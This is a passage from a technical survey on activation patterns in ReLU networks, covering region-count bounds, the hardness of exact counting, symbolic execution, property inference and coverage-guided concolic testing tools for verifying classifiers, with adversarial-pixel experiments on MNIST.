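Folding needs carefully chosen weights, and Hanin and Rolnick asked how many patterns a network has when nobody has chosen them for this purpose. They proved a bound for feedforward networks whose weights and biases are random. For any sufficiently large cube of inputs, the expected number of patterns per unit of volume is at most

$$\frac{(TN)^{d}}{d!} \qquad \text{if } N \ge d,$$

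and at most $2^N$ if there are fewer ReLUs than inputs. Here $N$ counts the ReLUs in all layers together, and $T$ is a constant that does not grow with $N$ as long as the assumptions hold with the same limits.

The theorem requires weights drawn from a continuous distribution, with no two connections sharing a weight. The biases must also have a continuous distribution, even given all the other parameters, and must not concentrate too much around particular values. On average, the pre-activations must not change too steeply with the input. These conditions are reasonable at the start of training. For standard random weights, the limit on steepness depends on the ratio of depth to width, so it's mild for wide networks.

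A network with one input shows why such conditions keep the count low. As the input moves along the line, the pattern changes only when some neuron's weighted sum of inputs crosses the level set by its bias. One neuron can cause many changes only if its sum swings back and forth across that level many times, which requires either large swings, and therefore steep slopes, or small swings with the bias set precisely among them. The sawtooth has slopes that double with each layer and biases exactly at the midpoint of the range. Random weights rarely produce slopes that steep or biases that precise.

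Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, obtain an exact limit for networks with one input and one output. They draw the weights and biases from normal distributions and let the width of every layer go to infinity. A neuron beyond the first layer then crosses zero once on average over the whole input line, as often as a neuron in the first layer. The expected number of bends in the output, divided by the number of ReLUs, tends to 1, so a deep random network of this kind has on average about as many linear regions as a single layer with the same number of ReLUs.

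### Before and after training

The theorem of Hanin and Rolnick does not rule out that training pushes a network towards the maximum, because $T$ may not stay moderate as the weights change. In one experiment to test this, they trained networks of several shapes on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count began near $N^2/2$, the formula for two inputs with $T = 1$. It dipped slightly, recovered, and never increased exponentially during 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

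Recognising digits might be too easy to need many regions. Hanin and Rolnick tested this by training networks with three layers of 32 ReLUs for 2,000 epochs to memorise random binary labels for random points in a plane. The formula predicts $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions, which matches the count at the start of training. The count rose during training, and rose more when there was more to memorise, but only by a small constant factor. Montúfar's construction shows that this architecture can have more than 34 million regions. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights did not bring the count close to that figure.

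Hanin and Rolnick also randomised some of the MNIST labels and counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The predicted count for a line is about one region per ReLU, or 96, and the measured counts again stayed close to that. These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training does not produce elaborate folding. But the networks were small and fully connected, and Hanin and Rolnick did not verify the proof for convolutional networks, in which many connections share a weight.

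### Five inputs and 784 inputs

For a network with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, the leading term is

$$\frac{300^5}{5!} \approx 2 \times 10^{10},$$

compared with $2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Twenty billion is still a large number. A program that dealt with a thousand patterns a second would take almost eight months. But it is a finite job that more computers can shorten, and a question about a small part of the input space may involve far fewer patterns.

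The same formula is little help for an MNIST image, which has 28 × 28 = 784 inputs. If the network has fewer than 784 ReLUs, the bound is $2^N$. A single layer of 784 ReLUs in general position produces all $2^{784}$ patterns, a number with 237 digits. With 1,000 ReLUs, $N^{784}/784!$ is about $10^{421}$, which is more than the $10^{301}$ combinations that exist, so the formula excludes nothing. It falls below $2^N$ only at around 2,400 ReLUs. For 10,000 ReLUs it is about $10^{1205}$, which is a tiny fraction of $2^{10000}$ but still far too many patterns to list.

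The experiments on MNIST count regions on a line or a plane, so they don't contradict this. A plane through the 784-dimensional input space is a two-dimensional input space, so the count on it grows like $N^2$. A single plane misses most of the network's patterns.

### Region counts as a measure of expressive power

Since the results on folding appeared, researchers have used the number of linear regions as a measure of what a network can express. More regions allow a closer fit to a complicated function. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, still cites the lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues as a mathematical reason for using deep networks. Hanin and Rolnick instead conclude from their results that depth may help more by making networks easier to train than by enlarging the set of functions they can represent.

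Recent counts in trained networks support their caution. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared supervised training, which uses labels, with self-supervised training, which learns mainly from the images themselves. They gave every method the same encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features. They then counted the encoder's regions on a plane through three images from different classes. They used a larger encoder for their second dataset, FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing.

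| Training method | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (labels) | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss (labels) | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SimCLR (no labels) | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo (no labels) | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam (no labels) | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |

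Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised methods produce far fewer regions. They also call the accuracy of these methods comparable, which is generous, since it is lower in every self-supervised row of their table. The table does show that region count is a poor guide to accuracy. On FashionMNIST, triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away, was more accurate than the classifier with about half as many regions. MoCo had more than four times as many regions as SimCLR and was less accurate.

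The training method also affected the count more than Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest. With SupCon, a supervised method, the number of regions on MNIST rose by 137 per cent in the first ten epochs and then slowly fell. This is still a change by a small factor, far short of exponential growth.

Making a task harder can reduce the number of regions a trained network uses. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this in *Expressivity Saturation*, using small fully connected networks. They kept the architecture and training procedure fixed, gave the training points random labels, and made the task harder by adding points. Then they counted exactly how many regions the trained network had within a bounded set of inputs. Beyond a certain difficulty the count dropped sharply, and in the hardest cases the network failed to form a useful boundary between the classes.

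This seems to conflict with the rise in the number of regions that Hanin and Rolnick saw when networks memorised more points. However, their count also failed to rise at the highest level of memorisation, where the network learned almost nothing. A plausible reading of both experiments is that harder data leads to somewhat more regions as long as training succeeds, and to fewer once it fails. Random labels are an artificial kind of difficulty, so it is unclear whether harder practical tasks have the same effect.

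Qi and colleagues also prove a simple limit that connects the task with the size of the network. On a straight line through the input space, a network has at most

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} (n_l + 1)$$

linear pieces, because each ReLU can change phase at most once within a piece that the earlier layers have left. A function with 1,000 pieces along some line therefore needs at least 999 ReLUs in one layer, or at least 27 in three layers. These are minimum requirements, and training may need many more.

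### How the regions fit together

Crossing a boundary between regions normally changes the phase of one neuron, so a region in a network of $N$ ReLUs has at most $N$ neighbours, one for each digit of its pattern. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that, for almost all weights, a region has at most $2d$ neighbours on average, where $d$ is the number of inputs, whatever the width and depth. With 300 ReLUs and five inputs, on average at most ten of the 300 possible single-digit changes lead to a neighbouring region.

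The average number of neighbours per region approaches $2d$ as networks grow, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 784 inputs, it can reach 1,568. In experiments on synthetic data and three benchmark datasets, Gaines and Bi found that regions containing data points tended to have more neighbours than regions without any.

In a network with $\ell$ layers of at most $m$ ReLUs, the distance between any two regions, measured by the number of boundaries one has to cross, is at most $(m+1)^\ell$, regardless of the number of inputs. This follows from the limit for straight lines, since a straight line from an input in one region to an input in the other passes through at most $(m+1)^\ell$ pieces. With three layers of eight ReLUs, any region is at most 729 crossings from any other, even if the network has 784 inputs and a huge number of regions. Finding a region with a particular property still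 requires knowing which direction to search.

Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) prove in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that, for almost all weights of a network without biases, sufficiently small changes to the weights do not affect which patterns can occur. The theorem gives no general bound on how small the changes must be, so it does not guarantee that rounding a network's weights preserves its patterns.

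### Counting exactly is hard

Zaslavsky's formula gives the number of patterns for one layer whose hyperplanes are in general position. Otherwise it gives only an upper bound, and Stargalla and colleagues prove that finding the exact number is then intractable in general, even for a single layer, because the problem is linked to a counting problem about graphs. For example, a layer with three inputs and three ReLUs might have pre-activations $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_3$ and $x_1 - x_3$. Each ReLU compares two inputs, and six of the eight patterns are possible, one for each way of ranking three numbers. The pattern 110 is impossible because it would require $x_1 > x_2 > x_3$ and $x_1 \le x_3$.

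With more inputs, we can draw a graph whose edges are the pairs to compare and add one ReLU for each edge. An activation pattern then gives every edge a direction, and the pattern can occur exactly when the directions contain no cycle. Counting the ways to direct a graph's edges without a cycle is #P-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of counting problems for which computer scientists believe no efficient method exists.

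For linear regions, the problem becomes harder with a second layer. Stargalla and colleagues show this by turning a logical formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The output is positive only near inputs that make the formula true, and zero everywhere else. If no assignment makes the formula true, the output is zero everywhere and the network has one linear region; otherwise it has more than one. Deciding whether a network with two ReLU layers has more than one linear region is therefore as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, so checking whether two such networks compute the same function is also intractable in the worst case.

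In this construction, a network can have far more activation patterns than linear regions. The first layer includes ReLUs that divide the range of each input at 0, 1/2 and 1, so a network with $n$ variables has at least $4^n$ activation patterns. With ten variables, a network whose output is always zero has more than a million patterns but only one linear region.

It is also NP-hard to estimate the number of linear regions to within a guaranteed factor smaller than $2^n + 1$ for networks with $n$ inputs and at least three layers of ReLUs. For ten inputs, this factor is 1,025. The result applies to the definitions of a linear region based on the function that the network computes, not to activation patterns.

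Papers use six different definitions, and Stargalla and colleagues prove that the resulting counts follow a fixed order. The number of distinct affine functions never exceeds the number of linear regions, which never exceeds the number of activation patterns. An upper bound on patterns is therefore an upper bound on all the other counts, and a lower bound on linear regions is also a lower bound on patterns. Confusing the definitions has led to errors. For example, Stargalla and colleagues found that one published algorithm counts regions under a different definition from the one its author stated.

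One can count the feasible activation patterns exactly by using linear programs to test each of the $2^N$ strings and keeping only a running total. This takes little memory but exponential time. Trained networks tend to have fewer regions than these worst cases, so counting may be much easier for them. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can exploit this.

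## Symbolic execution along the path of a single input

A tool can analyse one activation pattern without counting the others. Running the network on one input gives a feasible pattern, so the tool has only one affine function and one list of linear inequalities to analyse. DeepCheck, the 2018 tool that rewrites each ReLU as an if-statement, works this way. Like concolic testing, it runs the network on a concrete input, but it analyses only the path that input takes. DeepConcolic, also from 2018, goes on to search for inputs that follow new paths.

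Gopinath and colleagues report that ordinary concolic execution could take a long time just to build the path condition for a single path, and that even a condition with one symbolic variable could be hard for an SMT solver to handle. A general-purpose tool writes the simple inequalities as long nested expressions that the solver has to parse and simplify.

### Carrying coefficients along with the run

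DeepCheck keeps the expressions short by storing only their coefficients. Each neuron has an array with one entry per input pixel. When the program computes a neuron's weighted sum, it computes the same weighted sum of the arrays from the previous layer. If the ReLU is off, the program sets both the neuron's value and its array to zero. For this one path, the arrays are the rows of the matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ from the earlier derivation. At the end of the run, each class score has one coefficient per pixel, which is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. In *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks* (2019), a follow-up to the first DeepCheck paper, Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues note that any existing gradient method could supply the same information.

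A coefficient is valid only for inputs that produce the same activation pattern. In the four-ReLU example, a small increase in either input raises the output at (0.3, 0.3), where the pattern is 1101, but lowers it at (0.9, 0.4), where the pattern is 1111.

DeepCheck ranks pixels by importance in three ways: by the coefficient for the predicted class, by the absolute value of that coefficient, and by the coefficient times the pixel's value. On handwritten digits, the third ranking follows the shape of the digit most closely. This resemblance is weak evidence that the ranking explains the decision, because background pixels have the value zero and always score zero in it.

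### Changing the label but not the pattern

DeepCheck also searches for adversarial examples. It makes one or two pixels symbolic and leaves the others at their actual values. The SMT solver Z3 then searches for values of the symbolic pixels that stay within the permitted range, keep every ReLU in the same phase, and give a different class the highest score.

Suppose the four-ReLU network's classification is "yes" when its output exceeds 0.2. At (0.3, 0.3) the output is 0.1, so the classification is "no". If $x_2$ becomes symbolic, the ReLUs keep their phases as long as $x_2 > 0$, $x_2 \le 0.7$ and $x_2 > 0.2$. The output is then $x_2 - 0.2$, which exceeds 0.2 when $x_2 > 0.4$. Any $x_2$ above 0.4 and up to 0.7 therefore changes the classification without changing the activation pattern.

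Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on a small MNIST network with 784 inputs and four layers of ten neurons, which classified 92 per cent of images correctly. They chose ten training images, one of each digit, and tried every pixel of each image to find the attackable ones, which can change the label on their own without changing the activation pattern. For two-pixel changes, they tried all 741 pairs of the 39 pixels that ranked highest by coefficient times value.

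| Digit | Attackable pixels | Pixels tried before a hit, scanning from the top left | Pixels tried before a hit, by importance | Top-ranked pixels needed for a two-pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 244 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 489 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 516 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 346 | 21 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 71 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 36 | 103 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 486 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 47 | 156 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 211 | 19 | 4 |
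| 9 | 3 | 240 | 13 | 2 |

All ten images had at least one attackable pixel, and testing pixels in ranked order always found one within 21 attempts. For nine of the ten, the four highest-ranked pixels contained a pair that changed the label, so the search had to test at most six pairs for these images.

The last column overstates the effect of changing two pixels, because a pair counts as a success even if one of its pixels could have changed the label alone. For the images of 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7, such a pixel was already among the top two. The second pixel helped with 1, 3, 8 and 9. For the image of a 3, DeepCheck found 93 successful pairs, of which 38 combine the one attackable pixel with each of the other 38 on the shortlist, and the remaining 55 contain no pixel that works alone.

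The experiment shows that such changes exist and that coefficients help find them, but it used ten images and one small network with modest accuracy, so it cannot establish how common the changes are.

### A tested path can still contain errors

In each of these cases, two inputs follow the same path, but the network gives the right answer for only one of them. Gopinath and colleagues call this surprising in their follow-up and note that earlier testing methods missed it because they searched for inputs that activate new neurons.

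Inputs with the same activation pattern can get different labels, because the pattern does not record which class score is largest. Inside the polyhedron of inputs that share a pattern, every class score is an affine function, so two classes tie along a hyperplane, which can pass through the middle of the polyhedron. If the program ended with if-statements that compared the scores, every path would have a single label. That label could still be right for some images on the path and wrong for others, since no branch tests what the image shows.

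Ordinary programs behave the same way. In the example from Baldoni and colleagues, the program fails on the path with `a ≠ 0` and `b = 0`, but only when `a = 2`. A test with `a = 3` and `b = 0` takes the same path and passes, so running one test per path would probably miss the bug.

Symbolic analysis can show whether a property holds for every input with a given activation pattern, while a single test checks only one input. For example, an LP solver can check whether a digit classifier gives the label 3 everywhere in the pattern's polyhedron. For each of the other nine digits, the solver checks whether that digit's score can reach the score of 3 within the polyhedron. If none can, the classifier gives the label 3 to every input with that pattern.

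They prove nothing about inputs with other patterns, so Gopinath and colleagues overstate the result when they write that a failed search proves robustness to changes in the chosen pixels. In the four-ReLU example, (0.1, 0.1) has the pattern 1100, and the output is 0 for every input with that pattern, so no change within the pattern can turn "no" into "yes". Raising $x_2$ to 0.8 does, because it switches on the fourth ReLU.

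Common attack methods do not keep the input within one activation pattern either. For comparison, Gopinath and colleagues attacked the same image of a 3 with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts many pixels at once in the direction that increases the network's error. The attack changed almost every pixel of the digit and produced an image with a very different activation pattern.

### Film reviews and Java programs

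The follow-up also applied DeepCheck to text. The network took the last 30 words of a film review as input and classified the review as positive or negative, with 76 per cent accuracy. Each word enters the network as a list of 30 numbers, so Gopinath and colleagues ranked the words by adding up the importance scores of each word's numbers. They made the numbers for the top few words symbolic, solved the constraints with an LP solver, and replaced each solution with the nearest real word. In one negative review, changing "irritating" to "stupid" and "this" to "mode" changed the network's classification to positive.

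Rounding to a real word weakens the method. The new word can lie outside the polyhedron, so they had to run the network again to check whether the label had changed, and sometimes it had not. Choosing words by importance required fewer replacements than random choice for seven of the eleven reviews they list, and more for the other four. One review needed 17 replacements, more than half its words.

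DeepCheck had its own symbolic analysis, whereas *NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) translates networks into Java so that an existing tool, Symbolic PathFinder, can execute them. The user marks inputs as symbolic and adds an assertion, such as that the label must remain 8. With one symbolic pixel near the centre of an image, the tool took 54 seconds to find that raising that pixel's value from 0 to 218 changed the label from 8 to 9.

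This approach gives access to mature software, but it is slow. Just classifying 100 images took 34 and 43 seconds in NeuroSPF for two MNIST networks and 32 minutes for a network that classified small colour photographs, compared with 0.1 seconds in the original framework. Usman and colleagues expected that making every input symbolic would not scale.

### Leaving some neurons free

A complete activation pattern may describe very few inputs. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) gives an example from a network with ten layers of ten ReLUs. A pattern that fixed all 100 neurons matched only one of the 60,000 MNIST training images, while a pattern that fixed only six neurons, all in the seventh layer, matched 5,333.

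A partial pattern $\sigma$ marks each neuron as on, off or free. It is a precondition for class $c$ if

$$\forall x\; \big(\sigma(x) \Rightarrow \text{the network assigns } x \text{ to } c\big).$$

Gopinath and colleagues compare activation patterns to path conditions in program analysis. Removing the constraint on a neuron's activation lets the precondition cover paths on both sides of that branch.

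Their first method starts from the complete activation pattern of one input. It removes the constraints on one layer at a time, beginning with the last, and after each step uses Reluplex, an SMT solver adapted to ReLU networks, to check whether the remaining pattern still guarantees the label. If removing a layer's constraints breaks the guarantee, the method restores them and tries removing them one neuron at a time. The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the width of the widest layer, though each call can be slow.

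They illustrate this with a network of two inputs, two layers of two ReLUs, and two classes. The pre-activations in the first layer are $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. For the input (1, −1), which belongs to class 1, the first layer has the pattern 10 and so does the second. The method can free the second layer, because the first layer's pattern already implies class 1. It cannot free the neuron for $x_1 + x_2$, since the input (4, 3) also has the other neuron on but belongs to class 2. The final precondition is

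$$x_1 - x_2 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad x_1 + x_2 \le 0.$$

Here the shorter pattern covers the same inputs as the complete one, because the first layer's phases determine the second layer's. In other networks, dropping a layer's phases from the pattern can add many inputs.

The shape of the region depends on which neurons remain fixed. If every neuron that feeds into a fixed neuron is also fixed, the region is still a convex polyhedron. If only neurons in a middle layer are fixed, the region is a union of polyhedra, one for each feasible combination of phases in the earlier layers.

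The second method finds patterns on a single layer from data. It runs many inputs through the network, records which neurons in the layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the label from that pattern. Each branch of the tree that leads to only one label is a candidate precondition. A solver can try to prove the candidate, or it can be tested on data the tree has not seen. Training the tree is fast, but a candidate that fits all the data can still be false, and Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the MNIST patterns.

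### Proofs in two steps

Layer patterns can also split a difficult proof in two. To prove that every input in a set $A$ leads to an output $B$, one can prove that every input in $A$ satisfies a pattern in a middle layer and that every input that satisfies this pattern leads to $B$. The first proof involves only the layers up to the pattern.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid collisions. The network has six layers of 50 ReLUs. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove directly that the advice would be "clear of conflict" in a certain range of situations, and seven minutes to prove it in two steps. The pattern came from the fifth layer, and the second step succeeded only after they had fixed 48 of that layer's 50 neurons. For another property, the direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. One part of the divided proof took an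 hour, and no check in the other part took longer than two hours and ten minutes. Many checks ran in parallel, so the total computing time may have been much greater.

The same experiment shows how little a single path covers. When all the neurons up to the fifth layer were fixed, it took 3,600 patterns to cover 5,532 inputs, or about one and a half inputs per pattern. The proofs succeeded for all 3,600 patterns and took an average of a minute each.

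### Activation patterns as specifications

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) argues that proofs of local robustness say little about new data because they cover only a small box around a known input. The largest box in the MNIST problems of the 2021 verification competition allowed each pixel to change by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel, so boxes of this size around the training images would not contain the test images.

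They propose partial patterns as an alternative. For each digit, they fix every neuron that has the same phase in at least 99 per cent of that digit's training images, and leave the rest free. They then use Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to check whether every possible input with that partial pattern receives the same label.

Marabou proved that it does for the digit 1, in a network with four layers of 256 neurons. The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 per cent. The abstract gives this figure for MNIST as a whole, but the patterns for the other nine digits matched only between 71 and 82 per cent.

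The 99 per cent threshold is a compromise. Fixing only the neurons that are in the same state in all training images of a 1 gives a pattern that matches 99 per cent of the test images, but the pattern also admits inputs with other labels. A threshold of 90 per cent fixes more neurons, which makes a proof easier, but the resulting pattern matches only 11 per cent of the test images.

One can also combine a pattern with a box. Geng and colleagues took seven photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, with known adversarial examples in a box of radius 0.012. When they considered only inputs that also matched the pattern for the correct class, they proved robustness for three of the seven at a radius of 0.12, ten times larger, though they checked only one wrong label per image. The adversarial examples are still in the box, but the proof does not cover them because they do not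 match the pattern.

A proved pattern guarantees which label the network will give, but not that the label is right. An image that looks nothing like a 1 could match the pattern for 1, and the proof would then guarantee the wrong label. Geng and colleagues are therefore generous in calling the pattern a candidate definition of the digit 1.

### Smaller patterns and larger networks

Many of the fixed neurons were unnecessary. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, freed neurons one at a time and kept each change if Marabou could still prove the label. For the digit 0, this reduced the number of fixed neurons from 751 to 480 and raised the share of matching test images from 72 to 99 per cent. The results for 1 and 4 were similar. The method needed one solver call per neuron, but a version that freed random groups used 33 calls for the digit 0 and still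 matched 93 per cent of the test images.

These gains remove much of the trade-off between proof and coverage on MNIST, but they depend on a solver that can handle the network. For VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, Geng and colleagues could only estimate which of 8,192 neurons in its last layers mattered, and they could not prove anything about the resulting patterns.

Later work has mostly extended the uses of partial patterns. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains individual decisions using subsets of the hidden neurons instead of the complete pattern. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) turned the 2019 property inference method into a public tool that calls Marabou automatically. Its rules can now set thresholds on neuron values as well as fix phases. The applications they list include monitoring a network in use and repairing it. NNrepair,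 for example, treats corrections to suspicious weights as symbolic, runs the network concolically on good and bad examples, and solves for corrections that satisfy the inferred patterns.

The proofs in the 2025 paper are modest. On a small MNIST network, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but the rule concerned the final layer, which has one neuron per digit, and the network had already done most of the classification by then. A rule for the digit 2 used the phases of neurons one layer earlier. After 20 minutes, Marabou had excluded six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three. Both checks covered only inputs whose pixel and neuron values stayed within the ranges found in the matching training images.

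Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 263,168 values from one of its layers for each image. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP will correctly tell cars from trucks. The rule for correct answers was right for every training image it matched, but for only 67 per cent of the test images it matched. The rule for wrong answers was right for 36 per cent of its matching test images. The researchers did not attempt a proof. With fewer than 500 images and so many values per image, there is a serious risk of finding rules that fit the training data by chance.

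A pattern is also specific to one network. After retraining, the same neuron may respond to something else, so the old pattern may no longer imply the label. For networks that control computer systems, *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) avoids this problem by deriving specifications from conventional algorithms for the same task. These specifications refer to inputs and outputs instead of neurons, so they can apply to several networks, and an engineer can judge whether they make sense.

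## Concolic testing and coverage of activation patterns

To find faults on paths other than a known input's, a tester has to run inputs with other activation patterns, but there are usually far too many patterns to try them all. Software testers have the same problem with program paths, and they usually handle it with a coverage criterion, a finite list of things that the tests must together do at least once. Statement coverage, for example, requires every line of the program to run in at least one test.

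In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Wu and colleagues presented DeepConcolic, which they describe as the first concolic testing method for neural networks. DeepConcolic constructs inputs that reach the targets set by a coverage criterion.

### Neuron coverage

Statement coverage tells a tester almost nothing about a network, because every input runs the same lines of arithmetic. Pei, Cao and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017), with neurons in the place of statements. In the version that DeepConcolic uses, a set of tests $T$ covers a neuron if at least one test turns it on. For a network with $N$ ReLUs,

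$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\, i : z_i(t) > 0 \text{ for some } t \in T \,\}\right|}{N}.$$

Full neuron coverage can be very easy to achieve. In the four-ReLU network from the earlier sections, the single input (0.9, 0.4) achieves it because its pattern is 1111, meaning that all four ReLUs are active. The other three patterns in the unit square remain untested.

The original version of neuron coverage is harder to satisfy because it counts a neuron only if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. A coverage figure therefore means little without the threshold and the network.

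### Sign-sign coverage

Avionics software has to meet a stricter standard called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4" contains three conditions. With a = 5, b = 1 and c = 0, the decision is true. Changing only a, to 2, makes it false, so these two tests show the effect of the first condition.

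Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) adapted this idea in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, the paper behind a tool called DeepCover. They treat a neuron $j$ as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Write $p_i(x)$ for the phase of neuron $i$ on input $x$. The tests cover the pair $(i, j)$ if they include two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with

$$p_i(x) \neq p_i(x'), \qquad p_j(x) \neq p_j(x'), \qquad p_m(x) = p_m(x') \text{ for every other } m \text{ in the layer of } i.$$

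Sign-sign coverage is the share of such pairs that the tests cover. In the four-ReLU network, the inputs (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9) have the patterns 1101 and 1110. Neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ stay on while $h_3$ and $h_4$ switch, so these inputs cover the pair $(h_3, h_4)$.

The comparison with MC/DC is weaker than it looks, because a neuron's value can change a great deal without changing its phase. In a worked example from the DeepCover paper, three neurons feed a fourth with weights 2, −7 and 1. Between the two test inputs, the first neuron switches off and the pre-activation of the fourth falls from 0.8 to −14, so the pair formed by these two neurons counts as covered. But the first neuron accounts for only 0.8 of the fall, and the rest comes from the second neuron, whose output rises from 0 to 2. Sun and colleagues count a neuron at exactly zero as on, so the second neuron has not changed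 phase, and the first neuron alone would have left the fourth at zero and therefore still on. Covering a pair shows that two neurons changed phase together, but it is not evidence that one change caused the other.

### Boundary coverage

Neuron boundary coverage, which comes from a 2018 tool called DeepGauge, concerns extreme values instead of phases. The tester records the lowest and highest values, $l_i$ and $h_i$, that each neuron takes on the training data, as *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains. The tests then have to push each neuron beyond both limits. In DeepConcolic's version, which uses pre-activations, the coverage is

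$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{ i : z_i(t) > h_i \text{ for some } t \in T\}\right| + \left|\{ i : z_i(t) < l_i \text{ for some } t \in T\}\right|}{2N}.$$

Suppose $z_4$, the last pre-activation in the four-ReLU network, stayed between −0.3 and 0.3 during training. The input (0.5, 0.5) gives $z_4 = 0.5$, which exceeds the upper limit. Its activation pattern is 1101, the same as for (0.3, 0.3), so a test can improve boundary coverage without taking a new path.

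All these criteria ask for far less than a test of every pattern. One of the networks in the DeepCover experiments has five hidden layers with 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 ReLUs:

| What the tests must cover | Number of requirements |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage: each neuron on | 378 |
| Boundary coverage: each neuron beyond each limit | 756 |
| Sign-sign coverage: each pair in neighbouring hidden layers | 22,852 |
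| Every activation pattern | up to 2³⁷⁸, about 6 × 10¹¹³ |

### How DeepConcolic constructs a test

For neuron coverage, DeepConcolic starts from one image and repeats the following steps.

1. It runs the network on the tests it has and crosses off every neuron that some test turns on.
2. Among the remaining neurons, it looks for the one that came closest to turning on, and for the test on which this happened. Pre-activations can be much larger in some layers than in others, so it first rescales them by a constant for each layer.
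3. It writes down linear constraints that keep every neuron in the earlier layers in the phase it has on that test, and that turn the chosen neuron on.
4. An LP solver finds the input that satisfies these constraints with the smallest change to any pixel.
5. If the new input is close enough to an image whose correct label is known, it joins the tests. If not, the tool tries again, and it gives up on the neuron after a set amount of work.

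At the end, the tool compares the label of each test with that of the nearest known image and counts the test as an adversarial example if the labels differ.

In the four-ReLU network, suppose the tool starts from (0.1, 0.1), which has the pattern 1100. The two neurons that are off have pre-activations $z_3 = -0.8$ and $z_4 = -0.3$, so, leaving out the rescaling, $h_4$ is closer to turning on. With $h_1$ and $h_2$ on and $h_3$ off, turning $h_4$ on requires $x_1 + x_2 > 1/2$. The nearest such inputs lie just beyond (0.25, 0.25), so the tool might add (0.26, 0.26). Turning $h_3$ on requires $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, so the tool then adds a point such as (0.51, 0.51). These three tests give full neuron coverage, which doesn't require testing the remaining pattern, 1110, in the far corner of the square.

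Flipping one neuron corresponds to negating one condition on a path in DART. DeepConcolic leaves the later layers and the other neurons in the same layer unconstrained, because none of them feeds into the flipped neuron.

Fixing the phases of the earlier neurons keeps the chosen pre-activation affine in the input, so an LP solver can find the input. If those phases could change, the solver would also have to choose among many combinations of them. The distance must also be expressible with linear constraints, which is possible for the largest change to any pixel but not for Euclidean distance. To change as few pixels as possible, DeepConcolic uses a search method that does not rely on linear programming.

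Each LP examines only one combination of earlier phases. Starting from (−0.1, −0.1), where all four ReLUs are off, the LP keeps the first three off, which fixes $z_4$ at −1/2. The LP for turning $h_4$ on then has no solution, even though (0.3, 0.3) turns it on. A failed LP therefore doesn't prove that a neuron is always off, and the tool may need to try again from another test. The input it finds also may not be the nearest one overall, since a closer input might have different phases in the earlier layers. The DeepCover paper says that this method returns a suitable pair of inputs whenever one exists, but this is true only when the earlier phases are fixed to those of the starting test.

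### What the tools achieved

Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with a time limit of 12 hours. They started each tool from one random image and averaged the results over at least ten runs.

| Neuron coverage | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, smallest change to any pixel | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, fewest pixels changed | 95.91% | 98.63% |
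| DeepXplore, three kinds of image change | 80.77–82.68% | 77.56–83.25% |

DeepConcolic reached more neurons, but DeepXplore finished in seconds. The tools also have different goals. DeepXplore looks for images that make several networks produce different outputs while also raising coverage, and it allows only changes such as different lighting or a covered patch. DeepConcolic's higher coverage in the table doesn't mean it is better at finding faults.

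The share of tests that turned out to be adversarial varied widely:

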